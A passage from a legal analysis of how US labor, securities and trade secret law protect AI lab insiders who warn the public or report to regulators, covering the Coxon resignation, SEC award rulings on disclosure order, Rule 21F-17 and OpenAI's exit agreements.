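The lab has an easier argument in the third row than in the second, particularly if it can show it identified the leaker before it learned of the SEC report. Publicity can also affect eligibility for a reward, under separate rules.

### Employees who speak together

Labor law protects some public statements that whistleblower laws do not. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. An employer may not fire them for doing so. The act can also cover one person who speaks for colleagues or tries to get them to act as a group.

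Employees' statements must concern their pay, hours or other working conditions, but the audience matters much less. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that employees can seek better conditions through channels outside the company. If several engineers told a newspaper that their lab made them work overnight before every release and disciplined anyone who objected, the National Labor Relations Act would probably protect them. They would not need to allege a crime or contact an agency first.

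The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to do things like hire, discipline or direct other employees. This depends on a person's actual authority, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may be protected, while one who assigns and disciplines staff is not. The act also excludes independent contractors, who include some lab insiders.

Complaints about the safety of a product are a weaker basis for protection. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians in a dispute with their station over a new contract handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, finding that they had acted out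 of concern for their patients and not over their own working conditions.

AI researchers who warn that a model could help someone build a weapon are in much the same position as the nurses. They would have a better claim if they complained that managers gave safety testers two days for a week's work and punished those who asked for more time, because that complaint is about working conditions, even though the public also has an interest in the result. Many real complaints would include both kinds of concern, and it is hard to predict how the board would treat them.

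In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They acted together, as the National Labor Relations Act requires, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. People that senior are unlikely to qualify as employees under the act. The signatories' claim to protection is also weaker because the letter asked for a change in public policy rather than in pay or hours. California's Labor Code may protect them better, because it forbids employers to control employees' political activity by threatening their jobs. In practice, most of them were probably protected by the number of signatories and the seniority of some.

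### Jacob Coxon's public warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Associated Press reports that he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

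Coxon gave a general warning. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. *Scoop* called him a whistleblower in its headline, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label. He said he had not revealed company secrets and was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

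Under the American laws described so far, Coxon is right. His warning would probably not have been protected under Dodd-Frank or California's § 1102.5 even if he had sent it to the SEC, because a prediction that competition will make companies careless does not identify a violation of any law. He therefore lost little legal protection by publishing it instead of reporting it privately.

The same is true of the other benefits. Without a securities violation, no case could have produced an SEC reward. He had little need for protection for disclosing trade secrets if, as he says, he disclosed none. He did give up anonymity, which would matter if he also knew about a specific violation and wanted to report it. SEC rules would still require the agency to keep the later tip confidential, but he would be an obvious suspect if the company learned of an investigation.

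The engineer has more to lose from a similar announcement. Suppose the engineer knew about the false statement to investors but posted only that the lab was reckless with people's lives. The post would not be protected from retaliation, and it would leave out the one fact the SEC could act on. It would also draw attention to the engineer before the agency had received anything. Writing to the SEC first would secure the retaliation protection. The engineer could still make a general statement later, though that might give the lab another reason for dismissal.

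If an insider is worried about something dangerous but legal, there may be no agency with the power to act, and the public may be the most useful audience. Senators responded to Coxon's posts within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. But few insiders can count on that much attention. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's reach with that of similar warnings by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and got about 1 million views, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and got 6.1 million. He attributes much of the difference to timing, including growing public hostility to data centres, and points out that wide reach does not make a claim more credible.

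An employee who published the same warning without resigning would have to rely on labor law for protection. Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). In the thread's last post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he asked lab researchers whether they should use the moment to demand different conditions. A current employee could describe such an appeal as an attempt to start group action. But the thread was about how companies build dangerous systems, and a lab would reply that it had little to do with the terms of anyone's job.

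Some of Coxon's former colleagues took this kind of risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon's account, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Leading a team may make him a supervisor, in which case labor law would not protect him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, which would have made it awkward for the company to punish employees who sided with Coxon. Employees at a lab with a less sympathetic chief executive could not rely on the same restraint.

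### What a former employee can still lose

A company can still affect the finances and career of someone who has resigned. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (become his to keep). He chose to leave before then, so losing those shares was not retaliation. He told Mills that he still holds equity in OpenAI. Former staff who hold OpenAI equity have some reason to be careful about criticising the company, because it once threatened equity that departing staff had already earned, through exit agreements that it abandoned in 2024.

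A former employer might also give a bad reference, warn other companies against hiring the person, or sue over a confidentiality agreement. Other people can do harm too, and whistleblower laws, which restrain only employers, don't protect against them. Hindustan Times reports that Coxon became a target for AI enthusiasts who saw his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation favouring the biggest companies.

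Those laws differ on whether they cover retaliation that begins after a person leaves. The Labor Department's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley count a company's former workers as employees. Appeals courts disagree about the False Claims Act. The Tenth Circuit held in 2018 that the Act does not cover retaliation against people who have already left, and the Sixth Circuit held in 2021 that it does.

Laws that cover former employees protect only those who made a protected disclosure. If Coxon said nothing beyond his posts, a former employer that gave him a bad reference because of them would probably not violate these whistleblower laws. Suppose instead that the engineer worked for a publicly traded lab, reported the false statement to the SEC, resigned, and then posted a general warning like Coxon's. If the lab told other companies not to hire the engineer, the SEC report could support a retaliation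 claim. The lab would argue that it was reacting to the post, and the engineer would have to show that the report contributed to the lab's actions.

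## How the order of disclosure decides an SEC reward

An insider who talks to a newspaper can still collect an SEC reward, but a tip usually earns no reward if SEC staff read the article and contact the insider before the insider files it. An insider who reports only to the company risks getting no credit from the SEC, which may get everything it needs from the company.

In 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on three such disputes. None of the whistleblowers received an award, but the court ordered the SEC to reconsider one refusal.

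### The conditions for an award

As Rogers (2026) explains in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Dodd-Frank makes a whistleblower eligible for an award when four things are true:

- the person provided the information to the SEC voluntarily;
- the information was original;
- it led to a successful enforcement action;
- that action produced monetary sanctions of more than $1 million.

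At the SEC's rate of 10% to 30%, the engineer could receive between $2 million and $6 million if the agency collected $20 million from the lab.

Under the SEC's rules, whether a submission is voluntary depends mostly on timing. A person must submit the information before the SEC directs a "request, inquiry, or demand" on the same subject to them or their lawyer. The same rule covers requests made as part of an investigation by Congress, another federal agency, a state attorney general, a state securities regulator or one of the securities industry's own regulators. A request from any of these bodies can end eligibility, even if the person was free to refuse it. Someone who already had a legal duty to report the information to the SEC is also ineligible.

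The same list can also help a whistleblower, because a person who volunteers information to one of these bodies before hearing from the SEC can still make a voluntary submission to the SEC afterward. If an engineer went to California's attorney general in April, received a call from the SEC in May and filed in June, the filing would count as voluntary. It would not if the engineer had gone to a newspaper in April instead, because the press is not on the list.

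Original information comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis. Someone who just forwards a news article does not qualify, but Congress made an exception for the article's sources. A journalist's source can therefore have original information but still lose the award by submitting it too late.

Information ordinarily counts as having "led to" a successful action in one of two ways, and the 120-day rule provides a third. Either the tip was specific, credible and timely enough to make SEC staff open an investigation or pursue a new line of inquiry, or staff were already investigating and the tip significantly contributed to the result.

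According to Rogers, SEC rules require whistleblowers to file Form TCR within 30 days of first providing the information. If the case succeeds, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award. The notice may come years after the tip, and the tip does not count as an application.

### The 120-day rule

If an employee reports through a company's internal procedures and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the employee as having come forward on the date of the internal report, which matters if a colleague contacts the agency in the meantime. The SEC also credits the same employee with information the company gives the agency because of the report, including the findings of any resulting internal investigation.

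That credit can be valuable because a company can search its own email and question its own staff. Suppose the engineer knows of one false statement about a missing test. If the lab's lawyers look into the complaint, find four more false statements and report all five to the SEC, the engineer can receive credit for all five.

The internal report has to go through the company's "whistleblower, legal, or compliance procedures" for reporting possible violations. A hotline clearly qualifies. A conversation with a manager is more likely to qualify if the company's policy names managers as a reporting channel, as OpenAI's does.

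Some staff face nearly the opposite timing. The SEC generally does not pay directors, executives, or compliance and audit staff for information that reached them through those roles. One exception applies once 120 days have passed since they told the company's senior legal, compliance or audit officials, or their own supervisor. Another lets them file sooner if the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to investors. A compliance officer who files 20 days after reporting internally may therefore be too early for an award, even though an engineer filing at that point would be well within the limit.

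In May 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against an employee who had at first reported misconduct only to her company (*Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, No. 25-1122). The company passed the allegations to the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty. She submitted information to the SEC only after that. She argued that her internal complaint had set off the events that led to the penalty, but the SEC refused to pay her a reward because she had missed the 120-day limit and had told it nothing before the case ended.

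She argued that the SEC's rule was narrower than the words "led to" in the statute, and that it was unfair to hold her to a filing requirement she did not know about. The D.C. Circuit declined to consider either argument because she had not first made it to the SEC. It did consider the SEC's refusal to exempt her from its rules. The SEC may exempt anyone when this is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest" and consistent with protecting investors. But in every earlier exemption she cited, the whistleblower had sent the SEC information before the enforcement action, and she had not. The court found the refusal reasonable.

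Her case is extreme, so it offers little guidance on an employee who files on day 130 of an investigation that lasts two more years. It does confirm that an employee who reports only inside the company has no claim to a reward, just as that employee has no retaliation protection under Dodd-Frank after *Digital Realty*.

### John Doe and the SEC's first call

Three weeks earlier, in No. 23-1124, the same court had ruled in the case of John Doe, who told the news media about misconduct at a large company. SEC staff opened an investigation after reviewing the news reports. Within days a congressional committee asked him for an interview and documents, and he cooperated. The SEC first contacted him in the following months, when it asked to join an interview he was due to give other agencies. He filed Form TCR more than eleven months after that contact.

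The SEC agreed that his information was original and had led to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, but it refused to pay him because officials had contacted him before he submitted anything. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit probes whistleblower bid for SEC award* (2025) reports that the judges doubted his position when they heard the case in September 2025. In April 2026, they upheld the SEC's finding that his submission was not voluntary.

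Doe relied mainly on the definition of original information, which makes an exception for journalists' sources. He argued that if Congress expected whistleblowers to talk to reporters, it could not have meant them to lose their awards for doing so. Rogers answered that the two conditions have different purposes, because originality concerns where the information came from and voluntariness concerns how it reaches the SEC. A source who talks to a reporter can still meet both conditions by telling the SEC before the SEC contacts them.

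Doe also called it arbitrary to give credit for an earlier report to Congress or a state attorney general but not for one to a newspaper. The court replied that the SEC works with these official bodies, which refer cases and share evidence, and has no such relationship with the press. This distinction looks weak on Doe's own facts, since the newspaper reports did reach the SEC and start the case. It makes more sense as a general rule, because an editor may hold a story for months, publish only part of it or drop it, and has no duty to send the documents to anyone.

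Doe also argued that Congress used "voluntarily" in its everyday sense, which covers anything people do of their own free will, even if someone asked them first. SEC staff had used the word that way when they stressed that they were seeking his "voluntary" cooperation. The court did not decide this argument because Doe had not made it to the SEC.

Doe did win on his request for an exemption. The SEC had rejected it in a footnote, explaining that paying him would not encourage people to come forward early. Courts rarely overturn such refusals, but Rogers found this explanation inadequate because the SEC had addressed neither Doe's cooperation nor the earlier cases in which it had waived the same requirement. The court sent the request back for a proper explanation but did not order the SEC to pay.

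In June the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case. In *Application Directed to the Honorable John G. Roberts, Jr. for an Extension*, Doe's lawyers, Kohn and Colapinto (2026), asked for more time to prepare a petition to the Supreme Court. The chief justice gave them until November 20, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

Kohn and Colapinto want the Supreme Court to take up a procedural question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Kohn and Colapinto argue that Doe could not have relied on that decision in the brief he sent the SEC in December 2021. The D.C. Circuit answered that he could still have argued in 2021 about what "voluntarily" means, whatever deference courts then gave the agency. This answer is somewhat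 persuasive because another whistleblower had made the same argument to the SEC by 2018, although the agency rejected it. A Supreme Court victory might only give Doe the chance to argue about the definition in a lower court.

### One day late

Desiree Fixler's case lets the courts reach that question more directly. Fixler worked for an affiliate of DWS, a group of financial companies, and learned that it was misleading investors about how far it followed its own environmental, social and governance policies. She reported this to her superiors and lost her job in March 2021. Like the engineer, she had noticed that what a company told investors didn't match what it did internally.

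The SEC's order in her case, which Kohn and Yoder (2026) attached to their *Petition for Review*, gives this sequence:

- August 1, 2021: the *Wall Street Journal* published her allegations, and SEC staff opened an investigation the same day.
- August 3: SEC staff contacted her.
- August 4: she filed Form TCR.
- September 25, 2023: the SEC ordered a DWS subsidiary to pay $19 million.

If the SEC collected the full penalty, an award would have been worth between $1.9 million and $5.7 million. On April 9, 2026, the SEC refused to pay her anything because its staff had contacted her the day before she filed. Her internal report could not help either, because the article appeared more than 120 days after her dismissal, and in any case the SEC treats the 120-day rule as separate from the voluntariness requirement.

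Fixler pointed out that SEC staff had repeatedly called her cooperation voluntary, in an email to her lawyer and in meetings. The agency replied that casual comments by staff do not bind it, because only the commission itself can grant an award. If staff tell a whistleblower in a meeting that her cooperation is voluntary, she can conclude only that the interview is optional, not that she qualifies for an award.

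Unlike John Doe, Fixler argued before the SEC that "voluntarily" should have its everyday meaning, citing a Merriam-Webster definition about acting of one's own free will. In response, the SEC cited the Oxford English Dictionary, whose definition includes not being "prompted, or suggested by another". It added that it had applied its own definition consistently since 2011 and that courts had read the word similarly in the False Claims Act.

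Dictionaries are little help, since both meanings are ordinary. The SEC has a better argument from the programme's purpose. If agreeing to an interview were enough, a witness could wait until investigators arrived and still claim a share of the penalty. Fixler's best reply is that Congress could have written a deadline into the statute but instead used a word that most people would think described her. Her appeal on this question, No. 26-1104, is before the D.C. Circuit, and Kohn and Colapinto mention a brief due on September 9.

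She also asked for an exemption, and the SEC's response shows how it may handle John Doe's request. The SEC discussed three earlier exemptions. In the first, the claimant had pushed hard inside the company for a correction before the reward programme existed, and went to the SEC after an industry regulator closed its inquiry. In the second, another agency had interviewed the claimant before the claimant knew the crucial fact. In the third, an authority had sent a request to the claimants' employer, which never told them.

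By contrast, the SEC wrote, Fixler gave no reason why she could not have reported to it before speaking to the newspaper. The SEC issued this order eight days before the D.C. Circuit faulted it for addressing John Doe's case too briefly. It can now give Doe a similar explanation, so his partial victory may result only in a more detailed denial.

### Tips that reach the SEC through someone else

The SEC can also deny a source a reward because it had already learned the information from someone else. On September 9, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* (Corso, 2026).

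Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*, reports that the journalist helped bring the evidence to federal investigators, and that an SEC official urged the journalist to tell the source to file a complaint. The court held, two to one, that the source's later submission had not contributed to the enforcement action, although the majority accepted that his disclosure had prompted the investigation.

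The case is probably No. 25-1152. The D.C. Circuit's notice under that number, *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), records that Judges Henderson, Childs and Pan filed a sealed opinion on September 1. Their division may have been apparent at the hearing. *Whistleblower Says SEC Rule Shift Cost Him Bounty* (Foretek, 2026) reported in May that a panel seemed split over a claim by an anonymous tipster who had not gone directly to the agency, probably in the same case.

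Jones, who used to manage Florida's public COVID-19 data and is fighting her own whistleblower case, concludes that people must now expose wrongdoing "in the correct order". That is true, but she explains the decision in terms of causation, which is not why John Doe lost in April. The question here was whether the submission to the SEC made any difference to the case. A source who spoke to a journalist first, then quickly sent the SEC documents the journalist did not have, might pass that test.

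The statute offers a reward to someone who "provided original information to the Commission that led to" a successful action, and this wording can be read in two ways. A whistleblower can argue that he qualifies if his information led to the action and he also gave it to the SEC, in either order. The SEC requires that he give it the information first and that this submission lead to the successful action. Its reading fits the aim of getting people to report directly, but it can leave the person who started a case without a reward, even when nobody else has a better claim.

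Two consolidated cases in the Eleventh Circuit (Nos. 25-13647 and 25-14016), which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, raise a similar problem. SEC staff found the whistleblowers' reports on their own and opened an investigation. The whistleblowers also filed Forms TCR, but the SEC decided that those forms had not caused the investigation, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*. In a February 2026 brief supporting the whistleblowers, the National Whistleblower Center (2026) argued that the SEC was contradicting its own regulations on original sources and its policies recognising the value of journalism to its investigations.

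If the SEC's position stands, a whistleblower who publishes and files at about the same time may have to prove that staff acted on the form and not on the publication, even if they filed before any official contacted them. A ruling for the whistleblowers would not bind the D.C. Circuit, but it could help people in other states. A whistleblower may appeal either to the D.C. Circuit or to the circuit where they live, so a California engineer could choose the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow either court.

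### Should the SEC pay sources who go to the press first?

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center and represents both Fixler and the John Doe of the April ruling, has been the leading critic of the SEC's position. Jones quotes him arguing, in response to the September decision, that sources who go to the media have produced large recoveries for the government, and that refusing them awards will discourage others and harm investigations. Schepis (2025), in a law review comment on sources who go to the media first, asks whether overly narrow technicalities are excluding people who would otherwise qualify.

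Doe argued in court that the SEC was acting unconstitutionally by withholding awards from people who speak to reporters before they speak to the agency. The argument relied on the principle that the government may not deny someone a benefit for a reason that infringes freedom of speech, which the Supreme Court applied in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972).

Rogers replied that the argument rested on a false premise. The SEC had denied Doe a reward because he did not come forward before it contacted him, and his conversation with the press was irrelevant to that decision. Someone who had told nobody until the SEC called would also have been denied. Doe could have told the SEC first, or the SEC and the press at the same time. The SEC's rules, she wrote, "do not penalize media disclosures made simultaneously with or after disclosures to the Commission."

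This answers the constitutional claim well but answers Kohn less completely, because a news story makes an early call from the SEC far more likely. SEC staff contacted Fixler only two days after publication. The SEC did not design its rule to punish speech, but a source who goes to the press first still takes a risk that a silent employee does not.

But a source who knows the rule can remove most of that risk by filing a form before the article appears. Kohn's prediction that the rule will discourage people therefore seems too strong for well-advised sources, who have a reason to contact the SEC sooner, as the agency wants, and can still talk to a reporter. The rule does the most harm to people who have never heard of it, because it cannot influence what they do and they lose an award afterwards. John Doe said that nobody mentioned a possible award to him until he hired new lawyers, and Jones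 notes that many employees, especially younger ones, do not know how to file a complaint.

The SEC could deal with such cases through exemptions without changing its definition. It objects that granting them only because someone was helpful would erase the difference between a whistleblower and a cooperative witness. That objection is weaker for a person whose disclosure started the investigation, as Doe's did, because an ordinary witness gives investigators evidence for a case they already have.

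The tax whistleblower statute of 2006, which Congress used as a model for the SEC's programme, lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pay people who report tax violations. Unlike the SEC's programme, it has no voluntariness requirement, so a call from the IRS does not by itself disqualify someone who has already spoken to a newspaper. Awards are generally smaller and discretionary when the case is based mainly on allegations from the news media, unless the whistleblower was the original source of those allegations.

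Doe argued that Congress must have meant the SEC's programme to work the same way. Rogers concluded that Congress evidently wanted something different, because it knew of the tax law and added the word "voluntarily". That reasoning shows that the word must add a requirement, but not that the requirement has to be the SEC's.

Going to the press does not replace reporting under the tax statute either. An award still depends on the IRS acting on information that the whistleblower brought to its attention. The statute also would not help the engineer, because lying to investors about a safety test is not a tax violation.

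### The engineer's dates

Suppose the engineer reports the missing test through the lab's compliance hotline on March 1. The 120th day is June 29. In every row of the table, the SEC eventually collects more than $1 million, and no official contacts the engineer first unless noted.

| What the engineer does | Is the submission voluntary? | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Files Form TCR on June 20 | Yes | The internal report counts, along with what the lab tells the SEC because of it |
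| Files Form TCR on July 10 | Yes | The internal report earns no credit, so the form must help the case by itself |
| Speaks to the press, hears from the SEC on June 8, files on June 9 | Probably not | Probably no award without an exemption |
| Files with the SEC and then speaks to the press on June 5 | Yes | Still eligible, but the SEC may dispute what started its investigation |

June 20 is 111 days after March 1. If the lab investigated the complaint and reported itself to the SEC on May 15, the engineer could still receive credit for everything the lab handed over. A colleague who sent the SEC the same information on April 10 would not take priority, because the SEC would treat the engineer's information as received on March 1.

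July 10 is day 131, and the engineer's award depends on what the SEC already knows. If the lab has kept quiet, the engineer's form can still start an investigation and earn a full award, so the extra days may cost nothing. If the lab reported itself on May 15, the SEC may already have the presentation, the test records and a list of witnesses. To earn an award, the engineer would then have to add something that significantly helped, such as a message showing that an executive knew nobody had run the test. Without such evidence, the delay could cost the engineer millions of dollars.

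In the third row, the engineer files on day 100, within the 120-day limit, but after the SEC's staff called on June 8, so there is serious doubt that the submission counts as voluntary. The engineer could argue that the SEC should treat the information as having arrived on March 1, the date of the internal report, but an employer is not on the list of bodies whose earlier receipt of information makes a submission voluntary, and the SEC told Fixler that meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other. A state attorney general is on the list, so the SEC's call would not have mattered if the engineer had also reported to California's attorney general before anyone asked.

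The engineer in the fourth row files the form in the morning and calls the reporter in the afternoon. Rogers said the rules permit this order, and a later call from the SEC cannot make the submission involuntary. But staff may open the investigation because of the article, without having seen the form. The SEC could then argue, as it did in the Eleventh Circuit cases, that the form did not prompt the investigation. The engineer's best protection would be to put more in the form than the newspaper prints, including the names of the people who should have run the test and the dates on which the lab showed investors the presentation.

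## Confidential documents, nondisclosure agreements and outside evaluators

An engineer who wants to give the SEC more than a newspaper could print will probably need to hand over documents that belong to the lab. The lab could respond by firing the engineer and suing, either for breach of a nondisclosure agreement or under trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a company keeps secret. Separate rules limit these two kinds of claim.

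### SEC Rule 21F-17

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids "any action to impede" direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). A company can break the rule just by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication.

The rule applies to both private and publicly traded labs. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) counts 34 SEC cases against public and private companies whose agreements did not explicitly allow reports to the agency. If an employee contacts the SEC first, the rule also lets SEC staff speak to that employee without the consent of the company's lawyers.

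Agreements that cover information about the legal representation of a client are an exception. The engineer could give the SEC the presentation the lab showed investors. Handing over a memo in which the lab's lawyers discuss whether the presentation was accurate would be much riskier.

A company can break the rule even if it lets people talk to the SEC. The shoe retailer Foot Locker allowed former staff to take part in SEC investigations, but its separation agreements made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC fined the company in May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

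In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, Bishop calls the rule "outrageously broad" because it covers any action by anyone. Foot Locker and the seven companies whose cases prompted the article all settled, so no court ruled on his objection in those cases.

The rule covers only communication with the SEC. An engineer who took the same documents to California's attorney general would have to rely on other law, such as § 1102.5, which bars employers from enforcing policies that stop employees from reporting violations to the government.

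### Immunity under trade secret law

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which Congress enacted in 2016, a person who confidentially reports suspected lawbreaking to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official cannot be held criminally or civilly liable for that report under any federal or state trade secret law.

The immunity also covers a secret included in a court filing under seal. A person who sues an employer for retaliation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they file it under seal and don't otherwise disclose it without a court order.

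A journalist is neither an official nor a lawyer, and a disclosure meant for publication is not made in confidence, even if the reporter promises to hide the source's name. An insider might argue that the statute covers disclosures made to officials "directly or indirectly", and that officials read newspapers. The Boeing auditors lost with a similar argument under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Tides*, and the lack of confidentiality makes it weaker here. Leahy and Grassley's Senate amendment proposing the immunity described its purpose as protecting "confidential disclosure" to the government or in a court filing.

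A private safety evaluator is not on the list either, but the word "indirectly" might help an insider who used one to reach an official. If the evaluator had agreed to pass a sealed file to the attorney general, the insider could argue that this was a confidential disclosure to an official. The argument would not work if the insider wanted the evaluator's own opinion of the file.

The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, because the insider must suspect a violation. It also does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an employee who sent a lab's secrets to the European Commission or Britain's AI Security Institute would need protection from some other law.

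The statute expressly covers trade secret claims but does not mention breach of contract. Rule 21F-17 covers those claims when the insider reports to the SEC. An insider who reports to another agency may have to persuade a court that enforcing the contract would be against public policy.

Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither can still sue a person it failed to notify, but it cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or legal fees from that person under the federal statute.

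Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, with a maximum prison sentence of ten years. But prosecutors must prove that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. An employee who takes a model's design to a competitor fits that description much better than one who sends a newspaper proof that the company made a false statement. A company can win a civil suit without proving the same intent.

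### OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

A contract can discourage reports even if the company never enforces it. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024, wrote that it banned criticism for life. In the passage Willison quotes, she added that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it, and that a departing employee could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars.

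OpenAI told former staff on May 23 that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units" of equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That is a reasonable defence to the charge that it punished critics, but Rule 21F-17 also covers threats.

One or more whistleblowers then complained to the SEC that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements could penalise workers who wanted to take concerns to federal regulators, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), their lawyer called the agreements clear violations of Dodd-Frank. He asked the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct they had deterred employees from reporting.

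On July 1 the whistleblowers sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. In the letter, which Law360 reproduces, they said they had attached the agreements to their complaint, and they cited the SEC's first case of this kind, against the company KBR.

A ban on criticising a company does not automatically violate the SEC's rule, so the whistleblowers had to show that OpenAI's agreements impeded communication with the agency. They could do this by showing, for example, that a ban on all criticism had no clear exception for regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to report to any government agency. But an employee with millions of dollars at stake might not trust a general policy to override a signed contract.

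Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Sam Altman. Grassley (2024) asked how many times employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, whether the company had agreed, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. A company that makes staff ask permission before they contact the SEC risks breaking Rule 21F-17 even if it always grants it.

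OpenAI answered that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for "all current and former employees" in May and had since updated its documents. Its earlier announcement was narrower. Quartz reported that the company would release former employees unless the ban on criticism also bound OpenAI. NDTV also mentions exceptions in a pledge OpenAI made to five senators in July.

Under OpenAI's October 2024 whistleblowing policy, staff could report concerns to outside authorities and give them documents. When it published a revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. Former staff are therefore much freer to criticise OpenAI than in early 2024, but still cannot publish its trade secrets.

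The SEC does not appear to have brought a public case against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have investigated and found no violation, decided that the changes were enough, or never pursued the complaint. The agency usually investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it. The Foot Locker fine shows that the SEC was still penalising other companies over their agreements almost two years after the complaint.

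### UL v. Callington

Joshua Callington inspected workplaces for UL, a company that checks whether its customers' suppliers meet social and labour standards. He started as a contractor in 2017, became an employee in 2019 and carried out more than 120 audits. He signed confidentiality terms in both roles.

In September 2023 he contacted a *New York Times* journalist without telling UL. That December the newspaper named him as a source in an article about auditors who failed to detect migrant child labour. UL then investigated and found that he had moved more than 76,000 documents into his own possession and personal storage accounts. He had shared an unknown number of them with the newspaper through Dropbox. UL fired him and sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and other claims.

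Callington asked the court to throw out the suit under Oregon's anti-SLAPP law. Such laws let a defendant end a case early if the plaintiff is using it to suppress speech on a public issue. In August 2025 Judge Andrea Wood, of the federal trial court in Chicago, accepted that Callington's statements concerned a matter of public interest. But she held that whistleblower laws do not create a public policy that protects someone who gives an employer's confidential information to the press.

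Arnold & Porter quote her as saying that whistleblowers "may receive some protection" from contract claims when they go to an appropriate government authority. Callington would therefore have had a better defence if he had sent a few relevant audits to a labour regulator. He could also have told the newspaper about child labour without giving it documents, although his agreements might have restricted some of what he could say.

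The decision allowed UL's suit to continue but did not settle whether Callington owed UL anything, and it does not bind California courts. But it adds to the risk that the Boeing auditors faced, because an employer can sue a source for money as well as fire them. Callington was an outside inspector of other companies' work, so the same reasoning would apply to an AI evaluator's staff who leaked what a lab had shown them.

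### How courts treat copied documents

Courts have no single test for when an employee may copy an employer's documents. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, the Sixth Circuit considered how the employee got the documents, who received them, what they contained and why the employee handed them over. It also considered the employer's privacy policy and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy.

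In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a former employee had broken her confidentiality agreement by copying almost 11 gigabytes of data for a False Claims Act case. The court left open whether public policy could ever excuse such a breach, but said that an employee would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary for the claim.

The engineer might need only the investor presentation, the log showing that nobody ran the test, and an executive's message about it. Each clearly relates to the false statement. Copying the safety team's entire folder in case something useful turned up would be harder to defend, especially if it contained details of how the lab builds its models.

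**Means of access.** The trade secret statute does not authorise other illegal acts, such as getting material by unauthorised means. An engineer who opens a test log as part of the job is in a much stronger position than one who opens it with a colleague's password.

Sending a document to the SEC or a lawyer is easier to defend than sending it to a reporter, but a company may object to an employee taking the document even if no one else has received it. OpenAI (2026) lists taking documents outside its computer systems as a form of theft, "unless protected by law". An engineer who saves a copy to a personal cloud account can therefore give a lab grounds for dismissal, even if they intended to send it only to the SEC.

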